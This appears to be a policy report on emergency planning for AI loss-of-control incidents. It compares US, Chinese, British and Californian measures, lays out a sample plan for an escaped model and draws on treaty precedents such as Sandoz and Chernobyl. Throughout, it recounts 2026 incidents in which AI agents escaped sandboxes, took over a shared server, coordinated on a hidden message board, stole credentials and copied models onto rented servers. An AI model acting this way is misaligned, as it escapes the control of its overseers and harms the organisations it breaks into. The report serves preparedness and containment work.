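The most detailed American guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test powerful AI agents. Three federal agencies published it in October, after a summer of sandbox escapes. They are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks and essential services. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that Google and Meta had escapes too, and that many of the companies' own researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands more.

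The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of the usual "AI". According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, President Trump ordered the change on 29 September, and existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies still use the old term. An "SI agent" in the practices is therefore an ordinary AI agent, not necessarily one smarter than a person.

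The term control incident also comes from the practices. In a control incident, agents breach limits that define their task or keep humans in charge. Their actions must be "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor an attacker told them to act. If an agent obeys commands that a criminal hid in a web page, that is a different kind of incident. A control incident doesn't have to harm anyone outside the company or even involve a computer network. An agent could move machinery or money without permission. A near miss is an event that caused no control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

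Under this definition, the agents' takeover of OpenAI's shared server on 5 July was a control incident, although California's law probably did not require a report. In its announcement, NSA (2026) describes control incidents less carefully, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" that the user did not intend. A developer who read only the announcement might conclude that an event confined to its own network did not count.

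| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | Collecting and analysing evidence; shutting down undesired activity |
| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; informing the public |

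Seven of the ten practices concern the developer's own premises. Developers should give agents only the access their task requires, restrict how agents can communicate, and find out in advance how an agent might copy a model's weights. They should assume that agents will often discover and exploit mistakes in the set-up. They should also decide how to grade incidents, hold drills, and open a channel for outsiders to report problems. With such a channel, Hugging Face's investigators could have asked about the OpenAI server name as soon as they found it.

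Johnson adds that executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff brief them on the risks. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July while its incident response leaders were unaware of the agents' message board. The agencies also warn developers against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Following this advice would require a real change. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there is too much data for people to read.

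The agencies have left a common severity score for future work, so each developer will grade its own incidents. An official comparing reports from two companies could not tell whether "severe" meant the same thing in both. Nobody checks whether developers follow the practices.

Parnes (2026) argues in the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is fair. Three of the practices do involve people outside the laboratory, but they depend on the developer knowing whom its agents have harmed and choosing to tell them. At Severnside, by contrast, the fire commander can start the external plan even if the company has said nothing.

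### Borrowed plans for everyone else

In December, CISA issued advice for government agencies and critical infrastructure on containing intrusions by AI agents more quickly (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). This belongs to the external side of emergency planning, since defenders can follow the advice without knowing who sent the agents.

The 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan covers the US government's own response. The FBI leads the pursuit of the attacker, and the Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, leads help for victims. Officials grade an incident by its likely effect on public health and safety, national security, the economy and similar interests.

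| Level | Name | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | None of consequence, or the report is unsubstantiated |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to affect these interests |
| 2 | Medium | May affect them |
| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable effect |
| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant effect |
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to large-scale essential services, the government's stability or people's lives |

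At level 3 and above, the agencies form a joint group to coordinate the response. The scale works when officials can estimate what an intruder will do next. They have dealt with criminals inside a hospital's network, but not with a powerful model that has copied itself somewhere and so far harmed nobody. One official could reasonably rate that case level 1 and another level 4, and the rating would decide whether the joint group formed.

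In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to work with industry on adding AI to incident response, including the technical kits that response teams carry. Ten months later, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of AI incident in *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST slides. The first covers attacks on AI systems, such as model theft, and the second covers harm caused by the misuse or malfunction of an AI system. The attack on Hugging Face belongs in the second category.

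Preparation for AI security incidents is further along than preparation for harm that AI systems cause. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes tabletop exercises on security incidents, the second of which tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. For harm that AI systems cause, NIST was still planning its recommendations in May 2026, when more than 400 people attended its workshop. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed deciding who is responsible for what among model developers, deployers, and users as a future task.

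### China's emergency system

China has gone further in including AI in its general emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for mass monitoring and prevention, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into phases of prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery.

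In September 2025 China's cybersecurity standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI. They sort incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with a model, and into four levels of severity. Because the guidelines address companies that provide AI services, they mostly work as an internal plan, like the American practices.

Zhang and colleagues think China's rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, while measures against an AI catastrophe remain underdeveloped. They propose that developers commit in advance to specific precautions for each dangerous ability a model may acquire. They compare their approach to fire safety, and are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. Their proposal therefore covers the first two phases and leaves rescue and recovery largely unchanged.

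The general emergency system is still an advantage because it has a chain of command that officials already use for floods and epidemics. Severnside's plan similarly takes much of its chain of command from the local civil protection plan. But after adding AI to a list of hazards, officials must also decide which AI accidents to prepare for and what the people near one should do.

### Proposals for wider plans

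An emergency plan needs clear criteria for when to activate it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also found that developers' safety policies differed on how to escalate one. The report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers write and practise escalation procedures. Delay is dangerous because containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

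Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026 sets out three classes of response for use once an incident has started. Class 0 covers closer monitoring, isolating a system and automatic cut-offs. Class 1 extends to national measures, such as shutting down parts of a network or denying the system computing power. Class 2 includes shutting down power supplies and taking measures across several countries. He reserves Class 2 for cases where people could still regain control at great cost. If they could not, he thinks no response plan would help, and the only useful work is to make such cases less likely.

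The framework does not supply the missing trigger, because Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of its scope. He argues that the response should work even when both are poor. That may be true of an automatic cut-off inside one company, but it is hard to accept for Class 2, where officials would need to be sure of their reasons before harming people on purpose.

Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors, argues against using cyber plans for AI incidents. Australia's National AI Plan puts AI incidents into the country's existing crisis framework, where the nearest category is the cyber incident, an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. An AI system that coaches someone through making a biological weapon affects none of these. If officials treated this as a cyber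 incident, the cybersecurity minister would lead the response and the wrong experts would be involved.

Grundy and Sadler want AI to have its own category and its own plan. AI companies and data centre operators would meet emergency managers before an emergency, and everyone would know who may authorise which measures. These could include restricting access to a model or pausing a service. Their argument is weaker for the breaches of July 2026, which were also ordinary cyber incidents for the organisations that the agents attacked. A government probably needs its cyber plan for breaches like these and another plan for cases that involve no hacking.

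CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) makes similar recommendations for the United States, including one lead agency for AI risks, plans for particular scenarios, regular exercises with companies, and a review after each incident. These measures would not need a large new regulator, which may make them easier for the current administration to accept.

California's proposals go further. On 18 November its government published recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and wider incident reporting. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), companies would have to prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to develop more powerful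 AI.

The shutdown order is the closest of these proposals to the fire commander's power at Severnside, because it would let someone outside the company act when the company would not. It would work best while the model was still only on machines that the developer controlled, because an order to the developer would not stop a copy running elsewhere.

### Why Britain's risk assessment leaves such events out

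Governments usually rank possible disasters by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those near the top. Britain does this through its National Security Risk Assessment, the basis for its public register of risks. Mengesha and colleagues report that the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those that assessors consider less likely than once in 100,000 years.

This process is hard to apply to an AI system escaping human control, because there is no past frequency from which to calculate a likelihood and experts disagree widely about when systems capable of escaping will exist. Some forecasts put the likelihood well above the cut-off, so an assessor who believed them could include the event. The register instead treats AI as a chronic risk, a slow pressure on society, rather than something that could suddenly become an emergency.

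A cut-off is reasonable because no government can prepare for everything, but leaving out an event whose likelihood is unknown has the same practical effect as deciding that it won't happen. Britain has a second process that could cover such an event. In 2026 the government assessed 23 of its abilities to respond to emergencies, whatever the cause, but nobody has the job of working out which abilities an AI crisis would require.

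### Planning by capability

One way to do that job is *capability-based planning*, which defence planners have long used and which Mengesha and colleagues proposed for AI in August 2026. It has four steps.

1. Planners collect scenarios that differ as much as possible. The team used four groups: loss of control, a dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Variety matters because a narrow collection distorts everything that follows. Of 15 national planning scenarios that the United States once used, 12 involved terrorism, and the list of abilities derived from them leaned the same way.

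2. They list government capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as containing a deployed model. The team listed 65.

3. They consider each capability in each scenario and answer three yes-or-no questions. Does the scenario create a need for it? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? They then rate its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales.

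4. They choose a rule for setting priorities. One rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing much damage. Another counts only those that change the course of a crisis.

In the case of the unreleased model on rented servers, the ability to cut off the model's computing power would count as indispensable, because the response would probably fail without it. A government that did not know in advance which companies to call might be unable to arrange the cutoff before the model moved. The side effects would be small if officials closed one account but serious if they closed a whole data centre.

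The team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities and judged that governments would need to prepare all but one of them in advance. In at least one loss-of-control scenario, 12 of the 13 were essential, while few were essential in the biological scenarios. If 12 capabilities are all essential, having most of them may be of little use. A government with an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each one right would get all 12 right only about 28 per cent of the time.

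Under California's reporting law, the state's Office of Emergency Services can receive a report, but the report helps the public only if someone can then find the system, contain it and repair the damage.

The choice of rule can change the priorities. Coordination, for example, helps in almost every scenario but rarely decides the outcome. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But when the team counted only measures that could change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a deployed model.

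These numbers should not guide a budget yet. The team members rated the capabilities themselves, each at most twice, and a full exercise would take thousands of judgements. The figure of 12 is the highest for any scenario. It might have been higher if the team had rated the other 52 capabilities, or lower if outside experts had disagreed with the first ratings. Raters also had to assume that a government lacked the abilities on which each capability depended, which probably made improvisation look harder than it would be. The team calls its ratings informed guesses where no state has ever acted. The method also does not show when a government should start building a capability.

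Mengesha and colleagues recommend that each government now name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and check whether it already has working relationships with the companies it would have to call. These steps would cost little and do not depend on the ratings.

### An emergency plan for one scenario

The gaps are easiest to see in an actual plan. The one below is for a case in which a Californian developer's unreleased model is found on rented servers elsewhere in the United States. Its headings follow Annex IV of the Seveso directive, which lists what an external emergency plan must contain.

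| Heading | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | The developer's own monitoring, under voluntary practices | Blank: a duty on anyone to look beyond the developer's own machines |
| Who starts the emergency procedures | Executives, inside the company | Blank: a named official outside it |
| Who takes charge off-site | The FBI and CISA, if the case is a cyber incident | Blank: a lead agency if the model has broken into nothing |
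| Powers | The cloud company can suspend its customer's account; police can seek a warrant if they suspect a crime | Blank: an emergency power written for this case, though California has proposed one |
| People and equipment | The developer's staff and any reviewers it invites | Blank: an agreed contact list and a team that has rehearsed this case |
| Who is told | The state, if the event meets the legal definition; affected parties and the public, if the developer follows the practices | Partly blank: a firm duty to tell those at risk |
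| What the public should do | General advice on passwords and accounts | Blank: a message prepared in advance |
| Return to normal | The developer checks its containment before resuming work | Blank: anyone outside to confirm that the danger has passed |

If the cloud company notices first, its staff see that a customer is running something unusual, but they can't recognise a model that nobody outside its developer has seen. They can ask the customer, who may be a thief or may be using a fake identity. If the right developer has opened a reporting channel and the staff guess which developer to call, it can confirm that the model is its own.

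At this stage nobody knows whether a person stole the weights or the developer's agents copied them, and the early evidence may fit either. The answer affects who should lead, because theft is a matter for the police and copying by agents without instructions is a control incident. The operator's rule at Severnside, to treat a doubtful case as a major incident, would be useful here because it starts the response before anyone knows the cause.

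Suspending the account stops the model on those servers but could destroy evidence of where else it has gone. Leaving the account active preserves that evidence but gives the model more time. The American practices include both collecting evidence and shutting down undesired activity. The plan should name the person who decides which comes first, and that person needs to be reachable at night.

Nobody has been hurt, so in California the duty to report would depend on the same debatable test of deception as it did for the attack on Hugging Face. The Office of Emergency Services may already hold the developer's summary of the risks from using its unreleased models. Under the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, the office must restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. This protects against leaks and theft, but responders in another state might not learn what the office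 knows unless someone had arranged to share it beforehand, as the companies at Severnside did with the maps they give the first fire commander.

The public probably has nothing to do in the first hours, and a warning with no advice would mostly cause alarm. The cloud company's other customers may need to check their accounts, and anyone whose passwords the model holds will need to change them. Officials could write messages to both groups now and leave blanks for the names.

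Recovery starts when the known copy has stopped. Officials would have to search for further copies and close the route the model used to get out before relaxing any emergency measure. Only then should the developer resume work on the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both ended their searches too early in July, so the plan should give the final decision to someone other than the developer.

A government could fill most of these gaps without new law. Within a few months, it could name a lead official, compile a contact list, draft messages and hold an exercise. It would probably need legislation to require cloud companies to look for such models, to require developers to tell those at risk, and to let an official order a shutdown.

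### Whether such plans are fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke examined plans for disasters that nobody knew how to handle, such as enormous oil spills and nuclear war. He called them "fantasy documents" and argued that they served mainly to persuade the public that somebody was in control. The organisations that wrote them had little relevant experience. Planners often made an unfamiliar disaster look manageable by comparing it with a familiar one, as when civil defence officials used experience with natural disasters to plan for nuclear war.

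The objection has some force for AI. Nobody has brought a powerful AI system back under control after it escaped on a large scale, so every estimate of how long that would take is a guess. Comparing an AI laboratory with a chemical plant could also reassure people in the way Clarke describes, because chemical accidents are well understood. A plan can do harm if it makes officials feel ready when they aren't, or helps a company get permission to build something it couldn't control.

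Mengesha and colleagues offer a partial reply. They accept that nobody can predict the crisis, so they plan for abilities that would be useful in many crises. Their plan therefore doesn't depend on the fantasy of knowing what will happen, but it still assumes they know what would work, and their ratings of effectiveness are guesses too.

The events of 2026 provide a better answer to part of the problem. AI agents have left their sandboxes, broken into companies and used stolen credentials. Responders learned that replacing credentials worked at Hugging Face and that a shared contact list would have saved time. A plan that includes these steps draws on experience, even if the next incident is larger.

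Officials can also test only some parts of a plan. They can ring every number on a contact list at any time, or ask a cloud company to suspend a test account and time how long it takes. Nobody can rehearse Gruetzemacher's Class 2, in which governments would cut off electricity to large areas, and a desktop exercise would show only that officials can discuss it. His proposals for extreme measures are therefore much closer to what Clarke had in mind than the plan for a single unreleased model is. Planners should publish the two separately, so that success in small exercises does not make the extreme measures seem more credible.

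Leaving blanks visible also helps. A table showing that nobody has the power to act makes a government look bad, so governments have a reason to fill such blanks with vague assurances. The figures on Seveso plans show how this could happen, since a plan can pass its test and still be generic text built around a few basic scenarios.

### The danger of emergency powers

Officials with the power to shut down an AI system could mistakenly stop one that was working properly and that hospitals or businesses relied on. They could also abuse the power to punish a company they disliked or to favour its competitor. The politics of AI in the United States make such abuse a realistic concern. In the announcement of California's proposed shutdown authority, Governor Newsom also attacked President Trump's AI policy, and a company that received an order from the state or federal government might reasonably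 suspect a political motive.

Mengesha and colleagues include this danger in their method. One of their four groups of scenarios is the concentration of power, in which the person misusing AI may hold a legitimate office. They also rate each measure's side effects separately from its effectiveness, so that planners cannot use one to obscure the other. A government worried about abuse could adopt only the measures that require its own money and effort and put nobody else's safety at risk, but it would then have to do without some of the strongest containment measures.

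The main argument for legislating in advance is that governments will act in an emergency whether or not they have prepared. An official without a defined power will use a vague one or privately pressure a company, and courts will find either harder to review. A statute can define the emergency, name the person who gives the order, make the order expire after a few days, and let the company appeal. These limits make abuse easier to see, though they do not rule it out.

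Gruetzemacher wants governments to limit the harm from a mistaken shutdown by preparing food, medicine and electricity supplies to withstand one. He adds that officials who expected less harm would be more willing to order a shutdown. He sees this as an advantage because hesitation could be fatal, but it would also make a mistaken or dishonest order more likely. The preparations are worth making anyway, because storms can also cut off electricity.

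The harm from a mistaken order also depends on which system officials want to stop. If an official wrongly ordered a developer to pause an unreleased model for three days, the company would lose money and research time, but almost nobody else would notice. A mistaken order against a model that millions of people use at work could do more damage than many of the accidents it was meant to prevent. A law could therefore let one official pause an unreleased model on modest evidence, but require much stronger evidence and a court's approval to pause a widely used one. The lower standard would cover the July 2026 breaches at OpenAI, where most of the warning signs came from unreleased models.

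## Warning other countries

A government can order a developer to pause a model, but it has no power over a copy on a server abroad. It has to warn the other country's government and hope officials there act. Countries have long had this problem with poisoned rivers, radioactive clouds and infectious diseases, and have agreed on warning systems for all three.

| System | What sets it off | Who tells whom | How fast | What help follows |
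|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso directive, Article 14 | An upper-tier site where an accident could affect another EU country | One government tells the other | Before any accident | Information for the neighbour's own plans |
| UN convention on industrial accidents (1992) | An accident, or an imminent threat of one, that could seriously affect another country | The country where it happens tells the countries at risk | "Without delay" | Other countries decide, when asked, whether to help |
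| Nuclear notification convention (1986) | A release of radioactive material that may cross a border and matter for safety there | The country tells those at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | "Forthwith" | Help on request, under a companion treaty |
| International Health Regulations (2005) | An event that may become an international health emergency | The country tells the World Health Organization (WHO) | Within 24 hours of assessing the event | Advice and experts from WHO |

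### Before an accident

The Seveso duty applies before any accident happens. Under Article 14(3) of the European Union directive, the government must give the neighbouring country enough information to write an external emergency plan, control construction near the site and inform its residents. Under Article 14(4), if a government decides that a site close to the border needs no external plan because it cannot endanger anyone beyond the site, it must send the neighbour its reasons. The neighbour cannot overrule the decision, but it can object before an accident.

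A duty to warn other countries works only for sites that the law covers. In January 2000 a dam burst at a gold-processing plant near Baia Mare in Romania, and water containing cyanide flowed downriver into Hungary. Romania was not yet in the EU, and the Seveso rules did not properly cover ponds of mining waste until the EU extended them in 2003. The emergency warning still went fairly well. Romanian officials alerted Hungary within about a day, which gave the waterworks time to protect the drinking water, though the cyanide killed fish in the river.

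### The Sandoz fire

Fourteen years earlier, the countries along the Rhine had done much worse. Early on 1 November 1986, a fire destroyed a warehouse of the Swiss chemical company Sandoz at Schweizerhalle, near Basel. *The Rhine red, the fish dead* (Giger 2009) puts the contents at about 1,250 tonnes, mostly insecticides. Firefighters could not let the fire burn out because a neighbouring warehouse contained phosgene, a poison gas. At least 10,000 cubic metres of the water they used ran into the Rhine, carrying pesticides and mercury compounds.

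Sirens sounded in Basel that night, and police vans with loudspeakers told residents to stay indoors with the windows closed. The local radio gave incomplete and contradictory information, and for some hours residents did not know how dangerous the smoke was.

According to a thirtieth-anniversary chronology in *The Rhine* (2016), published by the International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine (ICPR), Sandoz did not inform the waterworks downstream until 3 November, two days after the fire. Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, says that Switzerland and Germany exchanged no information, although the fire was right at the border, and that the German authorities could do little but watch.

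Sandoz's statements were misleading. It first said that a harmless red dye had coloured the Rhine, which was true, but the dye marked highly toxic mercury compounds. The company did not report until 18 November that the warehouse had also contained 1.9 tonnes of endosulfan, a highly toxic insecticide.

The delay did less harm than it might have because the river carried the pollution slowly. Measurements from Bad Honnef, about 480 kilometres downstream, show that the pollution passed about a week after the fire, so the waterworks there had several days to prepare even after a late warning, unlike places near Basel. Waterworks along 900 kilometres of the Rhine, as far as the Netherlands, eventually stopped taking water from it, according to ICPR's *Prevention of accidents and security of industrial plants*. One small town had to rely on tanker lorries for its drinking water. A faster warning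 would have given the waterworks more time, but it could not have saved the eels, which died along 400 kilometres of the river.

A country that takes its own measurements depends less on its neighbours' honesty, because it can detect releases that nobody has reported. Monitoring stations also found atrazine, a weedkiller that had not been in the warehouse. It came from another Basel company, Ciba-Geigy, which had begun sending contaminated wastewater to the treatment plants a few days before the fire. About 0.4 tonnes of atrazine reached the river. Giger found that the company had failed to report its own accident as the regulations required, but had not been using the fire as cover.

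In 1988 the Rhine ministers agreed on measures for storing dangerous substances, basins to catch firefighting water, and warning and alarm centres. Switzerland and Germany now jointly run a monitoring station at their border, as do Germany and the Netherlands at theirs. Umweltbundesamt says that accidental pollution of the Rhine has fallen by more than 99 per cent. Better warning can explain little of that fall because warnings, unlike basins, do not keep chemicals out of the river.

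### A contact point that is always open

The 1992 convention of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) applied the idea of a permanent alarm centre much more widely. UNECE's members also include the United States, Canada and countries in Central Asia. The convention's text, on the UN environmental treaty portal InforMEA, requires each country to name a contact point for accident notifications and one for requests for help, preferably the same office, and to keep both working at all times.

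The convention also requires each country to tell its neighbours about hazardous sites that could harm them. If countries disagree about whether a site qualifies, either side can ask an expert commission for advice. Each country writes the off-site plan for its own territory and should try to make it compatible with its neighbours' plans.

UNECE's *Industrial Accident Notification System Manual* (2018) describes how an alert works. An official at the contact point logs in to a secure website and fills in an early-warning report with the location, the substance, the quantity if known, the weather, the expected course of the accident and the measures already taken. The official sends it to selected countries or to all of them, and the UNECE secretariat always gets a copy. Contact points that receive the report should confirm receipt and start their own emergency plans. They can ask questions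 in a discussion thread below the report. Officials can practise in a separate test mode, which has a different colour scheme.

A country that asks for help must describe what it needs. The others must decide quickly whether they can provide it, and they may refuse. The convention excludes nuclear accidents, most transport accidents on land, the accidental release of genetically modified organisms, and accidents at military installations.

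### Chernobyl

Nuclear accidents have their own treaty because of the Chernobyl disaster, which happened six months before the Sandoz fire. A reactor at the plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear power plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and the staff at first suspected their own reactor. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and that evening the Soviet news agency published a statement a few sentences long.

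Moscow's silence delayed protection in other countries. Stable iodine protects the thyroid best when people take it before the radioactive cloud arrives or within hours of it. Poland learned of the cloud from its own monitoring stations on 28 April and started handing out iodine the next day, eventually to more than 10 million children. A call from Moscow on 26 April would have given Polish doctors about two more days.

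Governments agreed the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986. The country where a release happens must report the time, place and nature of the release, then keep sending updates. The IAEA passes the information on to other governments and keeps a contact point open around the clock. The duty covers military reactors as well as civilian ones, but reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary.

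Even with the convention in place, a release can go unreported. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. No government reported an accident. Scientists who compared the readings traced the release to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied responsibility. The levels in the rest of Europe were too low to harm anyone, so it is debatable whether the release met the convention's threshold for notifying other countries.

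### The 24-hour rule for disease

The International Health Regulations used to cover only a short list of diseases. In 2002 and 2003 China was slow to report SARS, a new and deadly respiratory illness, and in 2005 governments rewrote the rules to cover any dangerous event. Officials now assess whether an event has a serious effect on public health, is unusual or unexpected, could spread internationally, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If it meets at least two of these criteria, the country's focal point must notify WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, such as smallpox, must always be reported.

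WHO can also act on information from other sources and ask a government to confirm it, as it did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 WHO's office in China found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, although the regulations expect a first reply within 24 hours. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues. Chinese laboratories had worked out the virus's genome more than a week before a team in Shanghai published it on 11 January, and Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

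The 24-hour notification period starts when the government has assessed the event. Local officials who fear blame can therefore delay notification by delaying the assessment, and their national government may be slow to find out.

Countries can also be penalised for honest reporting. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021, soon after its scientists identified it. Within days many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa, although the variant was already circulating elsewhere. Bans like these give health ministers a reason to delay reporting.

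### What exists for AI

Each of the three systems that operate during an emergency has a named office in each country that answers at any hour, a common threshold for using it, and a central body that passes on warnings or at least keeps a copy. The threshold is especially relevant to AI because none of the three treaties makes a country wait until someone has suffered harm, whereas most of California's definition of a critical safety incident requires that harm has already occurred.

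None of these has an AI-specific equivalent. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, and no AI treaty required American officials to tell German ones. California, New York and the EU each define a reportable incident differently, and developers report to authorities in those places, not to other governments. The EU's rules do cover foreign developers that sell their most capable models in Europe, who must report serious incidents directly to the European Commission. The rules do not apply to systems built only for military purposes.

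*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), prepared for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, compared the readiness of 24 countries. The team looked for public evidence on 22 indicators and placed each country in one of five tiers for each indicator. It counted the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

| Arrangement | Countries with a relatively stable version, out of 24 |
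|---|---|
| Monitoring and identifying risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies and standards | 14 |
| Cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises | 7 |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | 6 |

Seven countries have a settled way to warn other countries, and twice as many take part in international bodies. The figures are rough, since a government that publishes little looks less prepared than it is. They may also overstate how prepared some countries are. The evidence sought for cross-border notification included membership of a general network of computer emergency teams, so even the seven may have no channel meant for AI. The comparison leaves out military AI.

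Computer emergency teams are still a good place to start, because they already exchange warnings about hackers across borders. One country's team could tell another's which passwords an AI agent had stolen, without a new treaty. But Grundy and Sadler's objection to Australia's use of cyber plans applies here too, because an AI system may help someone make a biological weapon without any hacking.

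An official could also use much of the UNECE form to report an escaped AI model. The official could name the model instead of the substance, give the number of known copies instead of the tonnage, and replace the weather with a list of the accounts and passwords the model was using. The location would be the hardest field to complete, because the form requires a point on a map. The official would also not know which countries to select, and would probably have to warn them all.

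### Proposals for an international channel

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest specialist contact points for cross-border incidents, criteria for escalating an incident and deadlines for responding. Governments would include the same details in their reports, such as the systems involved and the severity of the harm, and hold joint exercises. As a model, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite an exercise that WHO ran in April 2026, in which several countries rehearsed their response to a disease outbreak.

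Somebody would have to keep the contact list and relay the warnings, though these suggestions would not require a new organisation. One candidate is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to establish in Shanghai in July 2026. The chair of an AI conference that month called for early warning, emergency response and international crisis-management mechanisms. Another candidate is the United Nations, which has more members and can act as a go-between for governments that do not trust each other. Either would be of limited use unless both the United States and China took part, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries.

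Relaying a warning would not be enough by itself, because the country that received it would still need someone at home who could act on it. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, warns that "reporting is not response" and notes that the United States has no federal plan for an AI system that crosses a dangerous threshold. The organisation is working with American officials and their European counterparts to test how well existing laws would work in a crisis.

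The most prominent proposal comes from Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and "quick to report incidents". Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

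The promise on incidents covers what developers tell governments and the public, not what governments tell each other, so as described it would not require the United States to warn Germany. It could still help by giving officials information to pass on, and reports in a common format would be easier to forward. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these could add a contact point and a threshold.

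Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that independent experts might work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Liam Byrne, the MP who published the transcript, asked whether companies would go along with such principles and complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence.

Governments may not be willing either. Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026) reported in September that President Trump rejects the global rules Burnham wants, while Britain builds a partnership with the United States on AI defence. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, also lists China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles. A narrow agreement on emergency contacts might survive these disputes better than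 the full compact, since a government could join it without accepting any limit on what its companies build.

### A military laboratory loses control

Suppose a government laboratory has trained a model to find weaknesses in foreign computer networks. The model has copied itself out of the laboratory and is running on rented servers in three other countries, but so far it has damaged nothing.

The government has strong reasons to say nothing. A notification would reveal that the model exists and roughly what it can do. Rivals might try to capture a copy or demand an inspection of the laboratory. The officials responsible might lose their jobs, and they may sincerely believe they can find every copy within a few days. Governments have also promised little about military accidents in existing treaties. UNECE's convention excludes military installations, and the nuclear convention lets each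 country decide whether to report accidents with weapons.

A country could also hide an AI incident more easily than the Soviet Union could hide Chernobyl in 1986. Instruments at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected the fallout, and the mix of substances and the wind direction pointed to a Soviet reactor. An AI agent leaves traces too, but they may not identify its owner. Hugging Face knew that a system of AI agents had attacked it, but at first could not tell whose they were.

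However, the government cannot shut down the remaining copies alone. The companies that could are abroad, and they have no reason to hurry unless someone tells them what they are hosting. If the agents move within hours, as they did in July, waiting even a day in the hope of a quiet solution could put those copies out of reach.

The other danger is that a foreign government mistakes the accident for an attack. If the model broke into a power company's network in one of the three countries, investigators who traced it to a military laboratory would assume the laboratory had sent it, and their government might retaliate. A warning that the model had escaped would be much more believable before the break-in than after it.

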